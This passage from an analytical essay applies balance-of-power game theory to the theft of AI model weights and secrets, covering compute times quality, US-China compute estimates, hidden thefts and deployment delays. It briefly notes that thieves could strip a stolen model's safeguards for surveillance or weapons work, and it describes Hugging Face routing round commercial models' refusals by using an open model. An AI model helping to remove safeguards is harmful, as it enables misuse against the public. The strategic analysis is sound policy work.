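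*Conflictual Peacetime International Politics* (Özgüler, 2013) leaves out coalitions and models states that divide their resources among their rivals in peacetime. A state's security against a rival is the resources it directs at that rival minus those the rival directs at it. Without a hegemon, cautious states that each pursue their own security as ambitiously as they can reach an equilibrium in which the two states in every pair direct equal resources at each other, and all states are equally insecure.

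Such matching remains possible after C's theft. In one arrangement before the theft, A and B direct 19 units at each other, A and C direct 10, B and C direct 10, and A and D direct 11. Once C has copied 20 units, it can direct 20 of its 40 units at each of A and B, which can each match them by moving 10 units from their mutual front. D does not have to move anything and is no less secure than before by this measure, but the measure covers only pairs of states in peacetime, and the threat to D is a joint attack.

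### How people play these games

In *An Experimental Test of a Theory of the Balance of Power*, Niou and Ordeshook (1988) tested the theory they had published two years earlier. A more recent experiment used the economists' model with 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii, who played in groups of three with powers of 20, 35 and 45 and a bare-majority rule. Each session had up to 15 games, and the players changed groups and drew new powers between games. The first two were practice. In the rest, each group competed for a pot of $5, which in some sessions rose to $20 or $50 for the final game.

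Both theories predict that all three players survive. Any two have a majority, so all three are essential, and any pact between two would end with the stronger partner expelling the weaker. In practice, all three survived in about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. In the first few games, more than half of the groups ended with one player eliminating the other two.

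At the start of a game, 73 per cent of proposals from players with 35 units were for a pact with the weakest player. When weakest players responded to a proposed pact, they accepted about half the time. When the weakest player proposed a pact to the 35-unit player and it went through, the 35-unit player later eliminated the weakest player 79 per cent of the time.

The players improved with practice. The experimenters classified 29 per cent of them as short-sighted in the early games and 19 per cent in the later ones. Larger stakes may also have helped. All three players survived in 62 per cent of the final games played for $50, compared with 40 per cent of those played for less. With only eleven sessions, the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in a direct comparison, although a regression on individual games showed an effect.

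The undergraduates could neither cede nor copy units, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about theft. It does suggest that a weak actor can be in more danger than the theorems imply, because its safety depends on recognising a bad offer. Governments have more time and advisers than the students had, but few have experience of a rival that has just acquired a copy of the leading AI model.

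Van Belle's seven-player simulation put human players in a more complicated world. It ran over the internet, enough times to compare distributions of power with the number of players left at the end. *Regime change and system stability* (Van Belle, 2000) used a seven-player simulation of this kind to study changes of domestic regime. These changes increased the threats to actors' survival, even though the simulation was designed to isolate the effects of the international system. A bystander's prospects after a theft may therefore depend partly on who governs its neighbours, which a list of resources does not include.

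### What the bystander can do

Suppose C has copied 20 units, so the division is (40, 29, 40, 11). D can try to survive by ceding resources, allying with the victim, or stealing as well.

Ceding resources saved E in the five-actor example, where A needed only 30 units to reach half of the total and E had 40. Here A and C each need 20 units to reach half and D has only 11, so ceding units to either of them would not save D. Giving them to B would not help either. No inessential actor can make itself essential by giving resources away. If D cedes some units, it loses all of them, but the gap between any two opposing camps shrinks by at most that number. D therefore still cannot close any gap that was too wide for it before.

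Ceding units to A before the theft would not have helped D for long. In the opening division, D could have given A 10 units to bring it to exactly half, which would have ended the bargaining. But C could still have made D inessential by copying just over 2 units, the same amount as before.

D and A, the victim, both have reason to resent C, but an alliance between them can no longer block B and C. Together they had a majority before the theft, and now they have 51 of the 120 units. If B joined them, the three would have 80, but A and B already win without D and could drop D whenever that suited them.

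D also cannot count on a quarrel among its attackers, which protects victims in Wagner's game. Before the theft, A would have held 51 of 100 units if it had absorbed all of D, so B and C would have had to prevent that. After the theft, any state that absorbs D holds at most 51 of 120 units, which is less than half, so the others have no need to stop it.

B and D together hold 40 units, as much as A or C. If they could commit to acting as one, the system would have three equal powers, all of them essential. But B is safe without D and would gain more by taking a share of D's resources, and no one can enforce a promise by B. D benefits most from an alliance with A before the theft, when the two can still win together and D can help protect A's network. D has as much at stake in that protection as A does, because a theft that deprives A of an advantage could lead to D's elimination.

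The remaining option is theft. The smallest gap between opposing camps of A, B and C is 29, and copying by D does not change it, because all three keep everything they have. D therefore needs 29 units of its own, which means copying 18 from A or C. The division would then be (40, 29, 40, 29). A and B would hold exactly half of the total, 69, so they would need D to win. All four actors would be essential again. A could also choose to give D the copy.

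D has little reason to stop at 18 units, however, and copying any more would endanger B. If D copies 20, the division becomes (40, 29, 40, 31), and a coalition needs more than 70 units. Any two of A, C and D can reach that, but B has only 69 with either A or C. B is now the inessential actor, although it too has lost nothing.

B can respond by copying 2 units to match D. D can then copy more, and the two can keep taking turns until both have caught up with A and C. At (40, 40, 40, 40), any three actors can win together, but no two can, and every actor is essential. A chain of thefts can thus restore the safety that the first theft destroyed, but whichever of B and D is behind is exposed until both catch up. The chain also assumes that D, which began with 11 units, can get as much out of A's model as A does.

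## How computing power limits or multiplies the value of a stolen model

If two thieves steal the same AI model, the one with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies of it. A balance-of-power model that treats the stolen weights as a single quantity of power doesn't capture this difference.

### Power as compute times quality

One way to include chips is to suppose that an actor's power equals its compute multiplied by the quality of its best model:

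power = compute × quality

Power here is an actor's compute multiplied by the quality of its model, meaning the useful work the model does per unit of compute. An actor with 10 units of compute and a model of quality 5 has 50 units of power, the same as an actor with 25 units of compute and a model of quality 2. Stealing a model gives the thief that model's quality but no additional compute. A thief with c units of compute that replaces its own model of quality q with a stolen one of quality Q therefore gains c × (Q − q) units of power.

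This simplification leaves out data, the skilled staff who adapt a model to new tasks, the weapons a state already has, and the industry that turns designs into objects. It also implies that enough chips can make up for a poor model, which is often false. If a model is too weak to find a flaw in some software, a thousand copies of it may not find the flaw either. No existing test measures quality on a scale where 4 means twice as much as 2, so the examples below illustrate how chips and models interact and do not estimate any country's power.

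Niou and Ordeshook's results on concessions do not apply to this version. A unit of compute is worth 5 units of power to an actor with a model of quality 5 but only 2 to an actor with a model of quality 2, so total power changes when chips move from one to the other. We can still ask whether an actor is predominant, because that only requires comparing its power with the combined power of all the others.

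### A theft that ends predominance

Suppose that A, B and C have 10, 8 and 4 units of compute and models of quality 5, 2 and 3.

| | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any theft | 50 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| B steals A's model | 50 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Only C steals A's model | 50 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| C steals it and passes a copy to B | 50 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Before any theft, A is predominant, with 50 units of power against 28 for B and C combined. If B steals A's model, B and C have 52 together and can block A. If only C steals it, they have 36 and cannot. The stolen model adds 24 units to B's power but only 8 to C's, because C has half as many chips as B and already had a better model.

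C can still benefit from the theft by passing the copy to B, which brings their combined power to 60. C has a strong reason to do so, because A could otherwise absorb them both.

### A theft that makes the thief predominant

Now suppose A, B and C have 4, 10 and 3 units of compute and models of quality 5, 1.5 and 2. Their power is 20, 15 and 6. A has the best model and the most power, but its power is just under half the total of 41, so nobody is predominant.

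If B steals A's model, B's power rises from 15 to 50. A and C have a combined power of 26, so B becomes predominant. When power was a single quantity, copying could at most make a thief as powerful as its victim. Copying still can't give B a better model than A's, but B becomes more powerful than A because it runs the same model on two and a half times as many chips.

Any model quality above 2.6 would give B more than 26 units, so B might become predominant by distilling A's model without getting the weights.

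A has few ways to counter B. It could give its model to C, which would raise C's power from 6 to 15, but A and C would then have only 35 units to B's 50. To block B, they would need to share a successor model with a quality of about 7.2 and keep B from stealing it too.

Other kinds of power would weaken this result. If each of the three also had 24 units of power that did not depend on AI, B would have 74 units after the theft, A would have 44 and C would have 30. B would then hold exactly half of the total, and it would hold less than half if each had more than 24 units of non-AI power. A theft can therefore upset the balance this badly only if AI makes up a large part of total power.

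In general, a thief can become predominant by copying a model only if it has more compute than its victim. A thief with the same compute or less, and a model no better than the victim's, cannot have more power than the victim, let alone more than everyone else combined.

This rule applies to the compute that each actor uses to run its model. A developer also needs compute to train its next model, but a thief can skip that training. Suppose that in the first example every actor normally reserves half of its chips for training. A then runs its model on 5 units of compute and has 25 units of power, while C runs its own on 2 and has 6. If B steals A's model and stops training, it can run the stolen model on all 8 of its units and have 40 units of power, more than A and C combined. This advantage lasts only until A uses its training chips to run its model, which would bring A to 50. Stopping training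 also puts B at a disadvantage later, because it isn't developing a successor to the stolen model.

### When every actor has the best model

If thefts continue until every actor has the best model, of quality Q, an actor with c units of compute has c × Q units of power. Total power is total compute multiplied by Q, so Q cancels and each actor's share of power equals its share of compute.

The division of compute therefore determines the outcome of a series of thefts. In the first example, A has 10 of the 22 units of compute, or 45 per cent, so it is no longer predominant once everyone has its model. In the second, B has 10 of 17, or 59 per cent, and would be predominant even if every other actor had the same model. An actor with the best model and more than half of all compute stays predominant however many rivals copy its model.

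A thief with less than half of all compute can also become predominant, but others can reverse this by spreading the model further. Suppose that A, B and C have 4, 6 and 3 units of compute and models of quality 5, 3 and 1, so that their power is 20, 18 and 3. If B steals A's model, B's power rises to 30, against 23 for A and C combined. A can respond by giving the model to C, which raises C's power from 3 to 15 and the combined power of A and C to 35.

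### Sharing a model with allies

Because a state that shares its model also keeps it, all members of a coalition can use the best model that any of them has, and the strength of the coalition is

(sum of the members' compute) × (quality of their best model).

When allies share their best model, their combined power is more than the sum of their separate powers whenever their models differ in quality. In the first example, B and C have 28 units of power separately. If C gives B its own model, of quality 3, they have 12 × 3 = 36 without stealing anything. If either of them steals A's model and shares it, they have 12 × 5 = 60. A small state with good spies and few chips can therefore be a very useful ally.

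The same arithmetic is a reason to pool compute around one good model. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. If democracies shared models as well as building data centres, a model improvement by any one of them would raise the value of all their chips.

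Even so, an ally may refuse to share a stolen model, because sharing it can reduce the ally's influence over its partners. After C steals A's model in the first example, C has 20 units of power and B has 16. If C gives B a full copy, B has 40, twice as much as C, and nobody can enforce a promise by B to stay allied with C. C could instead give B a weaker model distilled from the stolen one. With a model of quality 3.75, B would have 30 units, and B and C together would have 50, just enough to match A.

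Sharing is more dangerous if the ally has most of the compute. In the second example, giving B the model would make B predominant, just as if B had stolen it. The gift is also permanent, since A cannot make B delete every copy if the alliance breaks down.

Each copy of the weights is one more target for thieves. If an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any one network in a year, and the chances are independent, storing the weights in two networks raises the risk of theft to 19 per cent.

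The owner could avoid some of these problems by running the model on its own machines and answering the ally's requests, which it could stop doing at any time. But then the model would use only the owner's chips, and the ally's chips would add no capacity to run it. The owner could instead install the model in the ally's data centres, but it would have to trust the ally, or the locks on the ally's hardware, to prevent copying.

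Once B has stolen A's model, A has less reason to refuse to share it with C, because withholding it from C no longer keeps it from B.

### Stolen weights and stolen secrets

Stolen weights lose value as the original owner improves its model. In the first example, B and C can block A by 52 units to 50 after B's theft. If A then improves its model from quality 5 to anything above 5.2, A is predominant again. This takes about three weeks if A's quality doubles every year. If B also shares the stolen model with C, they have 60 units together and A needs a quality above 6, which takes about three months at the same rate.

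Algorithmic secrets stay useful longer than stolen weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can apply a stolen training method to successive generations of models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

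The difference appears if B and C ally in the first example and share everything they have. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that the quality of A's model doubles every year and that A's secrets would let B triple the quality of its own model each year until it nearly caught up. Suppose also that B and C would make no progress without those secrets.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
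|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| B and C with stolen weights | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B and C with stolen secrets | 36 | 72 | 216 |
| B and C with both, keeping pace with A | 60 | 120 | 240 |

If B steals only the weights, B and C can block A for about three months. The secrets alone would not let them block A until about 22 months have passed, and A may have absorbed B and C by then. If B steals both, it is protected while it is still learning to build models.

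Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that using a stolen training recipe requires enough compute, data and engineering talent, although a thief that lacks these can sell or pass the recipe to someone better equipped. Compute may limit the value of stolen secrets even more than that of stolen weights, because training a leading model takes far more chips at once than running a few copies of it. Skilled staff also matter, as they did for states that tried to imitate foreign weapons.

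The distinction is also imperfect, because weights reveal some of the methods used to make them, and a model that is good at AI research can help its thief develop new methods.

### How much is a stolen model worth without matching compute?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that theft could cancel out almost any American advantage. A rival that steals the weights gets the product of trillions of dollars of investment and the work of the owner's best minds. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would not have helped China much without the methods behind it. Theft would become dangerous once models could automate AI research. If China stole such a model just before AI progress accelerated sharply, it could use the copy to speed up its own research, and the American lead would vanish.

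Aschenbrenner considered algorithmic secrets even more urgent, and estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He based this on a trend of better methods cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, which makes a two-year lead equivalent to roughly ten times the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a similar yearly rate for language models from 2012 to 2023. By comparison, Aschenbrenner estimated that American export controls on chips raise China's compute costs perhaps threefold.

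A thief gains a factor of ten over what it would have without the secrets, but this does not put it ahead of the victim, which uses the same methods on its own chips. If the victim has seven times as many chips, it still has a sevenfold advantage after the theft.

Banerjee's short and admittedly hasty blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives several reasons to expect less from stolen weights. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer built it. A thief might sell them to another state for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that buyers would pay much if models that anyone can download are only a few months behind.

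Banerjee sees more value in a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. If such a model makes AI research five times faster, a thief could get the same speed-up and might overtake the leader. This is close to Aschenbrenner's worst case. Both arguments depend on how much AI research is limited by ideas, which a stolen model can supply, and how much by experiments, which require chips. If chips are the main limit, the thief catches up at first but then falls behind again, unless it keeps stealing or the victim slows down.

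Some uses of a stolen model need little compute. Banerjee mentions that thieves could train away a model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism. Surveilling a whole population takes many chips, but a group that wants help with one weapon may need to run only a few copies of the model. Multiplying compute by model quality understates that danger, which depends mostly on whether the model is good enough for the task.

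### The compute gap between the United States and China

Aschenbrenner thinks matching American models might be enough for China to win, because China could build more data centres than the United States. That would resemble the second example, in which B has the chips and A has the model. But according to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

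Other estimates are similar. Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China and a lead of six to nine months in models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the compute ratio at about nine to one and considers it a more important advantage than a few months of research. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, in the military.

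China has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter as many as America's Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they would provide less than 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. A shortage of fast memory is holding Huawei back for now, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap by 2030. These estimates are based on the chips' rated performance, and the gap in practice is probably wider because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

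Individual sites show the same pattern. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite images of cooling equipment and records of chip sales. The estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

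Suppose that the United States, China and the rest of the world have 72, 10 and 18 units of compute. If all three had the best American model, the United States would still have 72 units of power to the others' combined 28. The other two would need to share a model about 2.6 times as good as the American one to match its power, so by this measure alone, stealing models cannot end American predominance.

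A theft would still narrow the gap. If model quality triples every year, as the efficiency of training methods does, a lead of six to nine months makes a model about 1.7 to 2.3 times better. If China stole the best model, American power would fall from 12–16 times China's to about seven times. This estimate is rough, because training efficiency differs from the value of a model's work, but it suggests that China has more to gain from chips than from weights.

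The value of extra chips may also fall as a country adds more of them. If power grew with the square root of compute, a 7.2-to-one lead in chips would give only a 2.7-to-one lead in power.

Epoch AI estimates that five competing American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The analysis above nevertheless treats the United States as one actor. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If five firms split the American 72 units equally, each would have 14.4, not very far ahead of China's pooled 10.

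Compute is also easier to move between countries than the product model implies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The true number could be less than half or more than twice that estimate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have slowed China substantially, but that they are less effective against a single training run than against a whole ecosystem. A country short of chips can use them to train one excellent model but may still be unable to serve as many users as its rivals.

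A thief can also rent chips abroad. Chinese models already run on American chips in commercial data centres, as Bresnick (2026) describes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Renting chips is riskier for a thief than owning them, because the operator or a government with authority over it can cut off access. Offering a stolen model to the public would also make it easier to identify. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on suspected copies.

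## Speed and secrecy: whether others can respond in time

In Wagner's game, a state under attack survives because one of its attackers can change sides before the other has taken too much. A thief that copies an AI model overnight leaves very little time to change sides.

Suppose A, B and C hold 100 units each, A and B attack C, and C uses all its forces against B. A then meets no resistance and takes 10 units a month from C, so after five months it would hold 150, half of the total. B has to stop A by then. If B needs two months to redirect its forces, it must start by the end of the third month, when A holds 130 units. If it needs four months, it must start by the end of the first. If it needs more than five, it must start before the attack on C begins.

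Wagner calls the exact form of this link between speed and survival somewhat artificial because it follows from the game's particular rules, but the general point does not depend on those rules.

Speed also determines whether a victim can end a war by ceding resources to the unopposed attacker, as Powell and Niou suggested. If the other attacker has time to make a counter-offer, it and the victim both do better by joining forces against the state that is about to receive the resources.

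### What an instant theft removes

In one of the earlier examples, B has most of the compute and A has the best model. B starts with 15 units of power, while A and C together have 26. Once B runs A's model on its own chips, it has 50. If B gained those 35 units over several years, A and C could see it growing and defeat it while it still had fewer than 26. If B gains them overnight, it goes from weaker than A to stronger than A and C combined before either can act.

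The lack of warning can also protect a weak state. In the division (60, 25, 15), B has to copy 20 units to end A's predominance. If B copied one unit a month, A would have more than a year and a half to absorb B, and a reason to do so, because it would expect to lose its advantage. If B copies all 20 in one night, B and C can already block A by the time A finds out. A fast theft helps the thief in both examples but endangers the others only in the first.

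A victim can also respond quickly by giving the model to an ally. If B steals A's model, A could send it to C on the day it discovers the theft. Sending a model takes hours, while ceding a province takes much longer and everyone can see it happening. Sending a model is therefore close to the kind of transfer that Powell and Niou had in mind, which is complete before anyone can respond.

But B now has the same model and can make C the same offer. A's gift wins C over only if it comes first or includes something B cannot match, such as a newer model or access to chips. C can also take the model and then stay neutral, since nobody can enforce its promise to help.

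### Catching up without stealing

A rival that doesn't steal also catches up, but more slowly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries developing AI, one of which leads. Capability is an index that runs from 0, for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

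The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. The diffusion rate δ is about 0.106 in the paper's calibration, so diffusion closes a little over a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and as better models help with the work.

If the leader halts, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, which weakens as the gap narrows. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

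Gan derives a simple formula for the case in which the follower's own research runs at constant speed. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

and, if the follower was keeping pace until then,

catch-up time / original lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

With no diffusion, u is 0 and catching up takes exactly as long as the original lag. Catching up takes twice as long when u is about 3.9, which means diffusion provides about 80 per cent of the follower's early progress.

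How quickly a follower catches up depends heavily on its compute. In the main calibration, the follower's own research achieves only as much as the leader could with 1.7 per cent of its own compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion.

Diffusion alone would never close the gap completely. At a rate of 0.106 per month, it would halve the gap in six and a half months and leave about 28 per cent of it after 12 months (e^(−0.106 × 12) ≈ 0.28). Theft immediately closes the whole gap between the two sides' models, because the thief then holds the same model as the victim. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief bypasses the research behind a model and could erase what may be years of advantage.

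However, the thief does not acquire the leader's ability to do research. In Gan's calibration, a follower with the same capability as the leader advances at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. If the leader keeps going, the thief immediately starts to fall behind again. If the leader stays halted, the thief needs about 37 months to advance as far as the leader could in its first 12 months at full speed.

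Stealing a better model also speeds up the thief's own research, by an amount that depends on when the theft happens. At the start of the period the paper studies, stealing a model six months ahead of the thief's own raises its research speed by about 14 per cent. By the end, AI is advancing so quickly that a model six months ahead is far better, and stealing it multiplies research speed by about five. This agrees with Aschenbrenner's view that theft matters most when AI is about to accelerate.

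These numbers describe a scenario, not any country's estimated position. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper sets δ to reproduce them, so the 12 months are an assumption. The more robust result is that catching up through diffusion gets harder as the gap narrows, while a thief who copies the model avoids this difficulty.

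The paper also defines a response window, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. A leader that has paused keeps its lead only if it can detect the advance and restart its own programme before the rival catches up. The window is 12 months at the start of a pause, but falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two because the rival's compute keeps growing.

Better protection of research ideas would lengthen the window. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months to the time a rival needs to catch up. But it would not help a leader whose rival can copy the model itself, because the window then lasts only until the rival can put its copy to use.

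### Thefts that nobody notices

A hidden theft breaks the theorems' assumption of complete information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Copying a file leaves the original in place, however, so any thefts may have gone undetected.

A coalition that underestimates its opponents can lose. Suppose again that A, B, C and D hold (40, 29, 20, 11), and that C secretly copies 20 units from A. A and D attack because they believe they have 51 units against 49 for B and C, but B and C actually have 69. A predominant state can make the same mistake. If A, B and C hold (60, 25, 15) and B secretly copies 35 units from A, B also has 60. A still expects to defeat B and C by 60 to 40, but it would lose by 75 to 60.

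If A discovers the theft, it may prefer to say nothing. C sees no point in resisting A's demands as long as it believes that A is predominant, but once it learns that B has A's model, it knows that B and C together can win. Companies also have reasons to stay silent, such as concern about how customers and investors would react, so a government may not learn of a theft even when the developer knows.

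Secret research poses a similar problem, but detection helps more against it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either race at full speed, set at 1, or keep to the slower speed g at which safety research advances. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag of L. A firm that secretly races while its rival holds back can therefore build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival knows. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed.

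When the risk of disaster is in a middle range, mutual restraint in this model survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. Halving the lag halves the lead that a firm can build in secret, but it does not halve a thief's gain, because the thief has the whole model on the first day. However, the thief has only caught up with the victim, while a firm that races in secret gets ahead of its rivals.

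### Suspected and false thefts

Perhaps more often, A will suspect a theft without being sure. Let p be the probability that B has copied all of A's lead in the division (60, 25, 15). If A attacks B and C, it gains their 40 units if B has not copied the lead and loses all 60 of its own if B has. An actor that cared only about its expected number of units would attack if p were below 40 per cent. Actors in Niou and Ordeshook's model put survival above any gain, so even a small p would stop them.

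In this case a rumour of theft protects B as well as a real theft would, so B has no reason to deny the rumour and might even start one.

False beliefs can also harm a bystander. Suppose the division is still (40, 29, 20, 11), and A, B and D wrongly believe that C has copied 20 units. If A and B threaten D, D could save itself by ceding 10 units to A, which would bring A to exactly half of the true total of 100. But D believes the total is 120, so it thinks that A would still hold less than half and that its own last unit would be useless to everyone. D therefore sees no point in ceding the 10 units.

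C could try to correct the mistake, but unlike a state wrongly accused of seizing a province, it can't prove its innocence. Even if inspectors search one data centre and find nothing, a copy of the weights could still be on a disk somewhere else.

IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, though not of stealing weights. A third government that believes the accusation still has to guess how much stronger the copying made those companies, and it needs that estimate to choose an ally.

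Models of AI agreements have mostly set this problem aside. In Gan's game, every report of a secret advance is public and true. The paper lists false findings and private monitoring among the complications that could make cooperation harder.

### Whether to hide a stolen model or reveal it

A thief that keeps its gain secret cannot use it to deter anyone. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but doesn't tell the Americans in time. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), which takes its title from the film, is about clandestine capabilities, meaning military capabilities that may stop working once an adversary knows about them. In the 1960s, for example, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because the Soviets could make their submarines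 quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States needed years to recover some of that ability.

A new tank, by contrast, still works when the enemy knows about it. A stolen model is more like the tank, because B's copy runs just as well after A discovers the theft. B could lose its access to A's network, and with it the chance to steal A's next model. A can also study its own copy for weaknesses that B's copy shares.

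In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to respond. They tested this on the history of American anti-submarine warfare. By this reasoning, a thief has some reason to reveal the stolen model, which is not unique because A has it too. But the thief also has reason to hide the route into A's network, which may be irreplaceable and which A might close within days.

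B can separate the two by showing what the model does and hiding where it came from. The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth worked, but apparently fed them misleading information about how. According to Green and Long, by 1988 the CIA had still found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth.

If B presents A's model as its own work, other states will also overestimate what B can do next. A country that has trained a leading model can probably train a better one, but a country that stole its model may have to steal again. Other states may therefore ally with B because of an advantage that fades within a year.

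States often disbelieve claims about secret weapons, but B could easily convince A that it has the weights by sending a few thousand of them for A to compare with the original. C and D have no original to check against, so they would have to see the model perform or trust A or B, both of which have reasons to mislead them.

Convincing third parties can matter more than convincing the victim. Holmes (2020), reviewing the later article in *Article Review 145*, notes that disclosure can help a state build its own coalition and break up a rival's, because people tend to side with likely winners. In the division (60, 25, 15), C has no hope of resisting A until it learns that B has copied A's model.

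B also gains little in this example by hiding the model and waiting for A to attack. B and C would then defeat A and divide its 60 units, but C could not let B end up with more than half of the 135 total units. B would therefore finish with at most 67.5, a gain of 7.5. If B reveals the theft, and B and C together threaten A, A can avoid a war by ceding the same 7.5 units to B.

A thief with more compute than everyone else has the opposite incentive, which is to hide the theft until its copy is running. In the example where B ends up with 50 units against 26, A and C could still defeat B before then, but afterwards B wouldn't need allies or deterrence.

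Work on military secrets fits this contrast. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* uses formal models and historical cases to identify when a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis. The state may do this as an alternative to military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. The last reason applies to the thief that fears absorption. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* notes that concealment delays an adversary's response, which is what the thief with the most compute wants. Disclosure can also lead an adversary to spend money on defences against something it only partly understands. B could exploit this by hinting at a theft that never happened, which might lead A to shut down and rebuild its network.

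Secrecy can make a stolen model harder for the thief's own government to use. Holmes adds that a completely hidden weapon may perform badly because nobody has practised with it. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many players may use a secret capability but learn nothing about how it works; one participant called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". This is less of a problem for a stolen model than for a weapon, because a small team in a closed data centre can use the model every day for research, programming or intelligence analysis, but officers who have never heard of it cannot include it in their plans.

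### From stolen files to usable power

Copied files do nothing until somebody runs them, although all these examples treat the thief's gain as immediate. The thief needs enough chips, software that can run the model, and people who can adapt it to their work. Removing the model's safeguards takes more training. An army or a ministry then has to change how it operates before the model adds much to its power.

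Others can use this delay to respond. In the example where B has the most compute, suppose B needs seven months to put A's model into full use and gains 5 units of power each month. It starts with 15 units and passes the 26 that A and C hold together after a little over two months, long before it has finished. If A discovers the theft after one month and immediately gives C the model, A and C have 35 units together, and B does not pass that level until the end of the fourth month. If A discovers the theft only after three months, B already has 30 units and is predominant.

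A long delay can also make the theft worthless. In the other compute example, B and C together reach 60 units once both use A's stolen model, but A passes 60 units after about three months if its own model's quality doubles every year. If B and C took four months to deploy the stolen model, the theft would therefore never end A's predominance.

Gan's game gives a rough idea of how much time inspectors would need. In its main example, which uses invented payoffs and costs, both countries will accept enough monitoring to deter a secret advance only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. If a theft counts as such an advance and the thief needs two months to deploy the model, the window is two months, and deterrence would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would accept. Inspectors would then have to uncover a secret advance in about five months on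 average, compared with 31 months for a 12-month window.

There appears to be no public measurement of how long a state would take to deploy a stolen model, but Hugging Face's response in July 2026 to an intrusion into its systems gives some indication of how fast a skilled organisation can move. The company, which hosts AI models, first tried to analyse the evidence with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then ran the analysis on its own infrastructure using GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released that model exactly one month before the disclosure, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*.

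A thief would probably find it harder to put stolen weights to use than Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Hugging Face specialises in handling such models, and Z.ai wanted people to use this one. Stolen weights may come without instructions or the software that the owner uses to run them efficiently. Investigating one incident also takes far fewer chips than supplying a whole government. The case suggests that the first useful work could begin within weeks, but it gives little indication of how long it takes to change the balance between states.

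A thief can buy chips, write the necessary software and train its staff on freely available models before it steals anything, and then have the stolen model working within days. Rivals may miss the theft, but large data centres are hard to hide. A state that waits for proof of a theft may therefore have almost no time to respond, while one that watches for unusual growth in a rival's compute could have months or years. Watching for such growth would also raise many false alarms, since a country building data centres for its own models looks much the same as one preparing to run a stolen model.

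## Preventive attack and sabotage when theft is expected

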